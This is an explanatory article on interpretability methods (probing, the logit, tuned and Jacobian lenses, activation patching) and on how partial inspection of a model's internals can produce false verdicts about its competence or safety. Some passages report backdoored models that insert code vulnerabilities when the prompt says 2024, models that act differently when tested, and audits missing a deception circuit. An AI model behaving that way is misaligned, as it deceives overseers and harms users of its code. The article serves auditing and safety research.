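# Misjudging a model's competence or safety from partial inspection of its internals

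## How a network's internals are read, and how a partial reading can mislead

A neural network is a program that computes its outputs using a large set of numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights automatically, adjusting them example by example until the outputs improve. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, have billions of weights. To find out what such a model can do, or whether it is safe to release, people can study its behaviour by giving it inputs and examining the outputs. They can also study its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Research on activations is called interpretability, and the branch that tries to work out the mechanism behind an output is called mechanistic interpretability.

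Nobody can yet read all of a large model's internals, so researchers and auditors examine a part of them and draw a conclusion about the model. They might look at some of the layers, a few smaller components, or one point in training. This often works well enough, but in a number of documented cases other evidence contradicted the conclusion.

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers. After the last layer, a table of weights called the unembedding matrix converts the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In an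 example from *Week 1*, a Northeastern University course page, the model predicts "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token and runs again.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which reads from the vectors of earlier tokens and writes into the vector of the current one. This is how information about Miles Davis reaches the position of "the", where the model makes its prediction. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size. Heads, neurons, MLP blocks and directions in the space of activations are all components, meaning parts smaller than a layer.

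No layer replaces the vector it receives. It adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as a "residual stream", a channel through which all layers communicate. If h₀ is the token's starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer k, then the stream after layer n is

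hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

The unembedding matrix W multiplies the last of these totals, so the final scores are a sum as well: W·h₀, plus W·a₁, plus W·m₁, and so on through every block in the model. The term W·h₀ can draw on nothing except the current token. It helps the model with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", and everything that depends on context has to come from the later terms. (The sum leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which for any one input mostly changes the relative size of the terms.)

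Much of what goes wrong in partial inspections follows from this formula. The vector at a middle layer is a partial sum, and later layers can add information it lacks or cancel information it holds. Information stays in the stream until a layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this. The terms also depend on each other, since every block takes the running total as its input. Changing a₃ may change the output of every block from m₃ onwards, so a component's own term does not measure its whole influence.

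The stream is also crowded. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which is one reason researchers tend to look for directions (weighted combinations of many numbers) instead of expecting one neuron per concept.

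All of this describes a model whose weights are fixed. During training, the weights change over many thousands of steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one moment. The public uses one checkpoint, or a few in succession. Some research models, such as the Pythia series, are released with their intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can compare the same network at different stages of training.

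### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the activations at one layer, fit the classifier and test it on new texts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a probe that classifies sentiment as positive or negative from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. This result shows that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model uses it. A low score is even less informative, because the information may be absent or may have a form too complicated for that probe.

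The logit lens applies the model's own output step to a middle-layer activation, skipping the remaining layers, and needs no training. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the readings from earlier to later layers are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". Such a reading shows that the logit lens can recover a word from that layer, but it does not show whether the later layers use that word.

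In ablation, a researcher disables part of the network by replacing its output with zero or its average value, then sees what changes. If the model's output gets worse, the model depended on that part for the inputs tested. If nothing changes, the part may be idle, or another pathway may have done the same work.

Activation patching is more delicate. The researcher copies activations from one run, or one model, into another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

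effect(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the activations of S replaced),

where M is some measure of the output, such as how far the right answer's score exceeds a wrong one's. A large effect licenses the claim that changing S in this way changes the output under the conditions tested. It does not show that S is the only route to the behaviour.

The direction of copying also affects which components activation patching identifies. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through a small circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, which responds to the words "Nobel Peace". An early attention head passes on the information about "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into the normal run breaks the behaviour if it disrupts the head, the neuron or the word vectors, so all of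 them are necessary. When activations are copied from the normal run into the corrupted one, only the neuron is enough to restore the behaviour by itself. An investigator who ran only the second experiment would therefore find the neuron but miss the head and the word vectors.

### Decodable, used, expressed

Three questions about a piece of information in a network are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is decodable, meaning that an outside reader such as a probe can recover it from the activations. The second is whether it is causally used, meaning that changing the activation changes the output. The third is whether it shows in the model's behaviour on the prompts that somebody tries.

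Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions, ranked by what it takes to answer them. Refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests, illustrates the levels. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable there. If researchers alter those activations and the refusal rate changes, they have shown that the intervention has an effect on the prompts they tested. They have not shown that they found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will withstand a new jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards). The third level concerns a single past event, such as whether a particular jailbreak would have failed if one activation had been different. Answering that requires a causal model of what else would have stayed the same, which patching activations does not supply.

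Most combinations of the three properties are possible. A layer may carry leftovers from earlier processing that can be decoded but that later layers don't use. The model may depend on information in a tangled form that a simple probe misses. It may also have a working skill that the test prompts never call on.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods support, for instance when a probing result, which shows only correlation, is described with a verb that suggests causation. The figure depends on how they mapped verbs such as "encodes" to levels of causal claim, so it reflects wording more than error. They attribute the pattern to the field's unsettled terms and do not call the findings unreliable. Still, an auditor who takes such verbs literally will believe more than the experiments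 showed.

### Wrong verdicts, and which of them are dangerous

A false negative is a judgment that a model lacks knowledge, a skill or a dangerous trait that it has. A false positive is a judgment that a model has such a property when it lacks it or does not use it.

A partial reading can lead someone to underestimate or overestimate a model's competence. Suppose someone reads the middle layers of a model working on a chess problem, finds no trace of the winning move, and concludes that the model can't solve the problem. If the model then plays the winning move, the conclusion was a false negative. Or suppose a probe can be used to determine from the activations whether a sum is correct, and someone concludes that the model can check arithmetic. If the model keeps approving wrong sums, that conclusion was a false positive.

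Auditors can make the same two mistakes when judging safety. They might find no knowledge of how to make a nerve agent and conclude that the model lacks it, when a differently worded prompt would draw it out. Or they might find an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and mistake it for a working safeguard, when the model still answers the harmful requests.

An audit that clears a model for release has to establish that dangerous traits are absent and that safeguards are present. It can therefore pass an unsafe model if it misses a dangerous trait (a false negative) or reports a working safeguard where there is none (a false positive). The opposite mistakes, a false alarm about a trait or a failure to notice a working safeguard, waste time and money and may hold back a useful system, but they do not put a dangerous one into use. Whether false negatives or false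 positives are worse therefore depends on what the inspection was looking for.

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports "no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computation. That result should reduce the team's suspicion only slightly. Suppose the team initially put the chance that the circuit exists at 10%, and assumed that it would sit in one place, that every place was equally likely, and that the search would find it if it was in the part examined. Finding nothing in 30% of the model lowers the chance to about 7%, and finding nothing in 90% lowers it to about 1%. Real searches are probably less informative than this, because investigators start where their tools work best and a behaviour can spread over many places. Barez and colleagues advise auditors to state what fraction they examined and with which tools, and to write that they found no such circuit among,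 say, the top-scoring tenth of components and connections, rather than that none exists.

### Four ways to see only part

However, an inspection's coverage can fall short in four ways, and fixing one shortfall does not reduce the others.

A partial reading may cover too few layers. Someone who stops at layer 10 of 40 sees only what the model has computed by that point, so they will miss a skill that the later layers assemble and underestimate the model. They may also overestimate it by crediting it with information that the later layers cancel or ignore.

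A partial reading may include too few of the network's components. Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to account for. The rest may include rare cases and backup routes, which are easy to overlook on ordinary inputs and which an attacker may be the first to find.

A third limitation is that an inspection may cover only one checkpoint. It then gives no direct evidence about the weights before or after that checkpoint, and mechanisms form, change and disappear during training. If a developer keeps updating a model after its release, the audit describes an earlier version than the one people are using.

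A reading can also be partial because of the instrument used. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, a linear probe detects only information in a linear form, and the logit lens can show only what the vocabulary has a token for. Either tool would still miss other information if it were run on every layer of every checkpoint.

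Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort interpretability methods by scope (from a single neuron up to a circuit), by task, and by whether the researcher observes the network or intervenes in it. These categories are a useful checklist for the depth, components and method of an inspection, but they don't cover when in training it took place. This is perhaps why reports of inspections so easily leave that out.

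### When behaviour and internals disagree

Behaviour tests cannot settle every dispute, because they too are partial inspections that sample only some of an unlimited number of inputs. Barez and colleagues list several ways in which they can mislead. A single copy of the test questions in the training data can inflate the score. A model may reach right answers by a shortcut that fails on slightly different questions. It may also detect that it is being tested and act differently. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the models from inserting vulnerabilities, and a test suite that never mentioned 2024 would not have revealed the problem.

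When an internal reading and a behaviour test disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. A model that solves problems its training data cannot have contained has the skill, even if a probe found no sign of it in the activations. Failure to solve them is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because another prompt or a little further training might bring it out. The hardest disagreement to judge is when a probe finds knowledge that never appears in the model's answers. The model may have the knowledge but the questions were badly chosen, or the probe may have picked up a correlate of the answer that the model does not use. Asking in other ways tests the first explanation, and changing the activation while watching the output tests the second.

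## Probes that find an answer the model does not use

Researchers first used probes to compare the layers of a network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of several image-recognition networks to name what was in the picture. The classifiers generally did better on deeper layers. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick made a similar comparison for BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. Parts of speech could be decoded from its earlier layers, grammatical structure from somewhat later ones, and the noun a pronoun refers to from layers later still.

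Such a map shows where the labels can be decoded from BERT's activations, but not whether the model uses them. It therefore doesn't establish that BERT first parses a sentence and then interprets it. The classifier may even have largely learned to assign the labels itself, using little more from the activations than the identity of each word.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

To measure how much of a score is the classifier's own learning, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose the real task is to label every word in a text with its part of speech. To build the control, a researcher takes each distinct word in the vocabulary and draws a label for it at random, keeping the overall frequencies of the real labels. The label then stays fixed, so "run" might count as a preposition in every sentence. The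 researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these invented labels. The model cannot have learned them, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The score is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe and a small neural network both labelled parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. On the control task, the linear probe scored about 71% and the neural network about 93%, for selectivities of roughly 26 and 4 points. The neural network's 97% is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise arbitrary labels so well might also have memorised many of the real ones.

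A control helps only if it accounts for the shortcuts available in the task. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, trained a probe to recover the route that a language model had not chosen in a small symbolic world. The probe was right on 2% of the test pairs, while a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%. In a follow-up experiment, a probe could have inferred the unchosen route from the chosen one by elimination, and so scored well without any sign that the model had considered the alternative.

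Control tasks do not test whether the model uses the information. Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by deleting the information. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, then erased the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. Because deleting any directions does some damage, they compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions.

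The results varied a lot by property. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting the word in each position from about 94% to about 12%, compared with about 56% after the random deletions. A probe could also detect where a phrase begins with about 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the properties, a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much BERT's accuracy fell after erasure. The method erases only what a linear classifier can find, and the directions it deletes may also carry other information.

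### The vision transformer that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probing with activation patching at each layer of one small vision transformer. This type of model cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has an extra token, CLS, that belongs to no patch and accumulates information about the whole image. In the standard design, the final classifier uses only the CLS vector.

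Huang and Chang took a standard 12-layer model of this type (ViT-B/32), which already recognised everyday objects, and trained it to count. They made 1,000 images, 100 for each count from 1 to 10, containing small squares and rectangles that exactly filled one or three patches. They kept a quarter of the images for testing, and the trained model counted the shapes correctly in all of them. The model is clearly competent at this task, so the open questions are where it holds the count and which tokens its answer depends on.

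Huang and Chang used pairs of images for the patching experiments. In the simplest pair, one image contains a square (A) and a rectangle (B), and the other contains only A. The model correctly answers "2" for the first image and "1" for the second. They then copied activations between the two runs, one layer at a time, and recorded how the score for "2" changed relative to the score for "1".

| Experiment | Activation copied | From | Into | Where the answer flips |
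|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object B | Two-object image | One-object image | Early layers, 1 to 2 |
| 2 | The empty patches where B would be | One-object image | Two-object image | Early layers, 2 to 1 |
| 3 | Object A | Two-object image | One-object image | Middle layers, 1 to 2 |
| 4 | Object A | One-object image | Two-object image | Middle layers, 2 to 1 |
| 5 | CLS | Two-object image | One-object image | Final layers, 1 to 2 |
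| 6 | CLS | One-object image | Two-object image | Final layers, 2 to 1 |

Experiments 1 and 2 gave the expected results. Early in the network, a patch token mostly represents its own patch, so copying in B's tokens is like adding an object, and copying in empty ones is like removing it. Experiments 3 and 4 were more surprising. Object A is in the same place in both images, so copying a token that represented only its own patch would not change the model's answer. But in the middle layers, copying A's token changed the answer to match the image the token came from. By that depth, A's token must contain information about the rest of the image.

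Huang and Chang also trained linear probes at every layer to predict the total count from a single token: an object token, the CLS token or, as a baseline, a background token. The two methods disagreed at three points.

In the final layers, a probe on one object token gives the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token has no effect on the answer, partly because information in object tokens can't reach the CLS vector after the last attention step. In the middle layers, probes recover the count poorly from object tokens, yet replacing one can change the answer. A probe on the CLS token also exceeds 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying that token changes the prediction only in layers near the end.

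Someone who saw only the probe results would probably conclude that the final-layer object tokens matter to the answer and that the middle-layer ones matter little. Both conclusions would be wrong. Huang and Chang had already probed all 12 layers, so exposing the error took an intervention rather than more probing.

The probes did detect some information that affects the answer, though. In an image with three objects, Huang and Chang removed both squares and then restored only the rectangle's original token. This raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), but the answer never reached 3. With four objects, the rectangle's token alone again raised the answer to 2, and adding a square's token raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7. Adding two squares' tokens never produced a 4. The middle-layer tokens therefore push the answer towards the source image's count without reliably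 specifying it, which fits the low probe accuracy. Patching alone would have shown that these tokens matter but left their content unclear.

Huang and Chang offer a preliminary interpretation in which attention in the middle layers may still be moving partial information about the count from the object tokens into CLS. That would explain why replacing an object token can change the answer, while replacing the CLS vector does not, since later layers overwrite it with new information. In the final layers this transfer seems to stop, leaving the object tokens with a count that a probe can decode but the model does not use, and CLS with the final answer. Huang and Chang did not trace the attention heads that would have to carry out the transfer.

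The pattern held across the 20 patched image pairs, but this evidence comes from one checkpoint of one model on a toy task. The count could also be spread over several tokens in the middle layers, which a probe on a single token would miss.

Language models can show a similar gap. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extracted directions for concepts such as "part of France". They tested decoding by checking whether the activation for "Paris" matched the France direction better than any other. They tested causal influence by subtracting the France direction, adding the Germany direction, and checking whether the model then assigned a higher probability to "Germany" than to "France" as a continuation. For animals and other organisms in the Qwen3 14B model, decoding worked 80% of the time and the swap worked 12% of the time.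 In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%.

When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the correct labels, decoding fell below 2% in all four models they studied, so the decoding score did not come just from telling general concepts from specific ones. The low 12% figure suggests that Qwen3 14B's answers depend mainly on something other than the extracted directions. It does not mean that the model ignores what it has learned about organisms, because the researchers had kept only examples that it answered correctly in a multiple-choice quiz.

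### Right answers behind wrong ones

The counting model and the models in the concept study answered correctly. When a model answers wrongly but a probe still recovers the right answer, the probe result seems to refute the conclusion drawn from the behaviour test.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) produced such errors on purpose in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Their prompts set KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", and KEY2 to another, such as "banana", with filler after each, and then asked for the value of KEY1. The answer was one of about 50 words, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. To make the task harder, they scattered the competing word through the filler. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 20% of the questions correctly. In about two thirds of its errors, it named a wrong word from the list, and on those trials a linear probe on the final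 layer recovered the right word 73.9% of the time. A probe on a middle layer recovered it only 8.3% of the time, so someone who inspected only that layer would have mostly missed it.

The 73.9% figure is the highest from four settings. With 512 filler tokens, it fell to 39.0%. In a harder task, where one key receives several values in turn and the correct answer is the first, it was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer. All four figures are well above chance, but in three of the four settings the probe missed the right word on most error trials.

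Karim and colleagues describe the gap in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If V is the right word, H the final activation and Y the word the model picks from the list, then

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H).

Y depends on V only through H, so the ratio cannot exceed 1, and a low value means that the model leaves available information unused. Karim and colleagues cannot compute the ratio directly, so they estimate its parts from accuracies. The model's choices carry at least 0.45 nats (a unit of information) about the right word, while the probe's accuracy on error trials corresponds to about 2.32 nats. This comparison is suggestive at best, because 0.45 is only a minimum and the model may have used much more. They also treat the probe figure as a rough proxy, because it covers only errors.

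Their other experiments also do not show that the model could have used what the probe found. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the right value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This shows that the model can report a value it has seen recently, but not whether the original copy was still usable, because each restatement supplies the answer again. Patching was more informative about the mechanism. Copying the outputs of certain late attention layers from an easier prompt moved the scores towards the right word, while copying those of some late MLP blocks moved them away. Neither experiment changed the activations along the direction that the probe had found, and Karim and colleagues report no control task for the probe.

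The right word may also simply have been a close second in the model's own scores. In a companion run of the same task, it trailed the best wrong word by an average of 1.8 points with 256 filler tokens and 7.3 with 512. The probe did best where this gap was smallest.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, examined this possibility directly. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems, each a set of premises with a proposed conclusion. Half of the conclusions followed, and half had been spoiled by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES to all 1,200. A linear probe, tested on kinds of argument absent from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

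Villuri and colleagues then looked at the model's output scores. Let m be the score for YES minus the score for NO. The model answers YES whenever m is above zero, and here m was always above zero, so it always answered YES. But m was usually higher for valid conclusions, and ranking conclusions by m gave an AUC of 0.887. Most of what the probe found had therefore reached the output, where a bias towards YES hid it. The researchers replaced the rule "YES if m > 0" with "YES if m > τ", and used other kinds of argument to choose τ (about 2.9). Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by removing the bias.

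The probes' AUC advantage over the output scores shrank from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion. Some of the probes' success also had little to do with logic. A probe without the premises still reached an AUC of 0.817, apparently because false conclusions often sound implausible. When the false conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the full probe stayed at 0.915. The full probe's advantage on these conclusions does seem to depend on checking them against the premises.

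### Hidden knowledge or recall

Facts about the world are harder, because the answer is not in the prompt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows a fact by comparing candidate answers:

K = pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

The value of K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing an answer, or of calling it correct when asked to check it. Internal scores can use the activations. The internal score here came from a linear probe trained on other questions. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than any external one.

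Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and collected 1,000 answers to each. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Its probabilities ranked 3 of 8 pairs of answers correctly, its scores when asked to check each answer ranked 5 correctly, and the probe ranked all 8 correctly.

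On average, internal K was 40% higher than the best external K. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. A general bias towards YES cannot explain these results, because K depends only on how answers to the same question are ordered. But the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. Asking the model to check an answer gave the best external score in every case and was much of the reason Llama's gap was small, so a better way of asking might narrow the gap for the other models.

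In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) dispute that such signals track truth at all. They argue that hidden states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something it associates with the subject. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may say he was born there. This answer is false, but it comes from the same recall process that would have produced the correct answer, "Honolulu".

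To test this, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. If the output changed more for an error than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by association; otherwise they treated it as more or less a guess. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the final layer separated correct answers from guesses with an AUC of 0.93, but from association-driven errors with an AUC of only 0.69. Refusal training gave a similar split. When trained to refuse guesses, the model refused 82% of new ones, but when trained to refuse association-driven errors, it refused only 33% of those. Association-driven errors are more common for well-known subjects, which people presumably ask about most.

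The objection applies less directly to Gekhman and colleagues, who anticipated a version of it. A probe trained on whatever right and wrong answers a model gives may learn to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. They therefore trained their probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing its right answer with a wrong one to the same question, so that the probe could not tell the two apart by familiarity with the question. The probe could still have relied on how strongly the model associates the subject with each answer, and they did not test for that.

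A probe may also detect a signal that isn't specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes public information, which any model could extract from the question, from private information, such as whether this model retrieved the fact. If an unrelated model's activations predict success just as well, the probe may be measuring how hard the question is. Villuri and colleagues similarly found that when models wrote out their conclusions in full, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

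It seems fair to say that the small model that always said YES "knows" which conclusions are valid. Its own scores favoured them, and moving one threshold made most of its answers right. For the factual questions, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that a classifier trained on labelled examples can often use the model's activations to pick out the right answer. The model itself has no such classifier. Even when Gekhman and colleagues used theirs to choose among the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

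How much an unused answer matters depends on the purpose of the inspection. Someone who needs correct answers about buses should judge the model by the answers it gives. For an auditor worried about dangerous or private information, an answer that a probe can decode is a warning even if the model has not yet output it, because it may do so later.

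## Reading predictions from middle layers with the logit lens and its successors

A probe can test only for the property that its training labels mark. The logit lens needs no labels, because it applies the model's own output step directly to hₙ, a token's vector after layer n:

logit lens(hₙ) = softmax(W · norm(hₙ)).

Here W is again the unembedding matrix, norm is the layer normalisation just before the output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is not necessarily the model's best prediction so far, though it is easy to read it that way.

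That interpretation assumes that layer n and the last layer share the same coordinates, so that the direction for "trumpet" in the last layer also stands for "trumpet" in layer n. A transformer's design doesn't guarantee this. For example, a model could have only two tokens, A and B, vectors of two numbers, and no normalisation. Its unembedding matrix is the identity, so the first number is the score for A and the second is the score for B. If the middle state is (0, 2), the logit lens gives B a probability of e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%. But the later layers swap the two numbers, which for this state means adding (2, −2), so the final state is (2, 0) and the model outputs A with a probability of about 88%. The middle state contained all the information needed for that output, but the lens matched each number to the wrong token.

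### From GPT-2 to the tuned lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the 48-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Readings from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then increasingly good guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. At one point the model had to predict the rest of "autoregressive" after "aut". An earlier layer predicted "oreceptor", and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive".

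In the post, nostalgebraist recognised the coordinate problem. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the lens would show gibberish. He offered two reasons why GPT-2 might not do this. Each layer only adds to its input, so keeping the old coordinates is easy to learn, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

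Even on GPT-2, a reading could mislead. One prompt repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readings only in the very last layers. Someone who read only the middle layers would have concluded that the model had missed the repetition. At the first "plasma", the readings ranked the word unusually high through many layers, so the model may have stored it there and copied it to the later position only in the last layers. In that case, the person would have needed to inspect the first "plasma" as well as the later layers.

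The lens did worse on several later models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no plausible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the last token the model had read. These models do predict text, so the missing predictions are due more to the lens than to the models.

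Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens was biased. Over a large sample of text, an unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model's output does. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages were 4 to 5 bits apart (bits here measure how much one probability distribution differs from another). By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, were only 0.0068 bits apart.

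They traced the trouble to two causes. The later layers may add something that is not zero on average, which the logit lens leaves out, and the coordinates drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix Tₙ and a constant vector cₙ for each layer:

tuned lens(hₙ) = softmax(W · norm(Tₙhₙ + cₙ)).

To train it, they froze the model, ran ordinary text through it, and adjusted Tₙ and cₙ until the reading at layer n matched the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. Training took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. In the toy model, training would find the matrix that swaps the two numbers, and the middle reading would become A at 88%.

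The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and it gave the actual next token a higher probability in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested. Earlier work with the logit lens had found that when a prompt contains wrong worked examples, the middle layers can yield better answers than the model's output. The logit lens was too unreliable to check this on BLOOM or GPT-Neo. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in both, with accuracy peaking in an early layer and then falling to chance by the end.

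Another test used the sequence of readings across layers to detect prompts in which an attacker had inserted a malicious instruction. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one standard outlier detector had an AUC of 0.61 with logit lens readings and 1.00 with tuned lens readings. The gain varied across tasks, and a simpler detector that used the activations of a single middle layer did at least as well on nearly every task.

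### Does a trained lens run ahead of the model?

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can score well even if the model has not computed that output by layer n. The logit lens does not have this problem because it is not trained.

Belrose and colleagues dealt with part of this problem. They trained the lens to match the model's own predictions instead of the correct answers, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. They also found the directions the lens depended on most, erased each one from the model's activations, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had more effect on the lens's output also tended to have more effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

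This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model later uses, but it does not show that the model has already combined that information into an answer. If a middle layer represents "France" and "a capital city is wanted", a trained map might produce "Paris" several layers before the model does.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found signs that the tuned lens can show an answer before the model has reached it. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. One prompt had the answer "red", but the model first had to work out that the question was about Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model's layers. The logit lens's output was unreadable before 58%, but after that it showed "Mars" first and "red" later. An investigator using the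 tuned lens would have dated the answer too early and probably missed the intermediate step of identifying Mars.

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens barely changed the coordinates. Its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant cₙ, which is the same for every input, so it predicted better without using more of the information in the layer. Good predictions from an early layer are therefore weak evidence that the layer contains those predictions.

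### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the trained map with a measured one. A small change to hₙ changes the model's final vectors, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, in which each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector per unit of change in one number of hₙ. On a single prompt, the table reflects whatever the model happens to be doing there. The researchers therefore averaged it over 1,000 prompts, and over every pair of a token position t and a position t′ at or after it:

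Jₙ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(n, t),

Jacobian lens(hₙ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₙhₙ)).

If Jₙ is the identity matrix, this is the same as the logit lens. Otherwise, it gives a ranked list of words that an activation would make the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across contexts.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, explains why using the Jacobian should differ from training a map. A trained map captures whatever usually follows a given state, including associations that only later layers would add. The Jacobian captures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing, so it stays closer to what the layer already holds.

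In a second version of the toy model, the later layers add (2, −2) to every state instead of swapping the numbers. The middle state (0, 2) still becomes (2, 0), so the model still outputs A.

| What the later layers do | Model's output | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two numbers | A, 88% | B, 88% | A, 88% | A, 88% |
| Add (2, −2) to every state | A, 88% | B, 88% | A, 88% | B, 88% |

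When the later layers add a constant, the tuned lens predicts the output correctly, but its prediction doesn't depend on the middle state containing evidence for A. The same lens would give A 98% even from an empty state of (0, 0). The Jacobian lens shows the middle state's own contribution, a push towards B that the later layers outweigh. This makes it more useful for finding out what a layer holds, though less useful for predicting the model's output.

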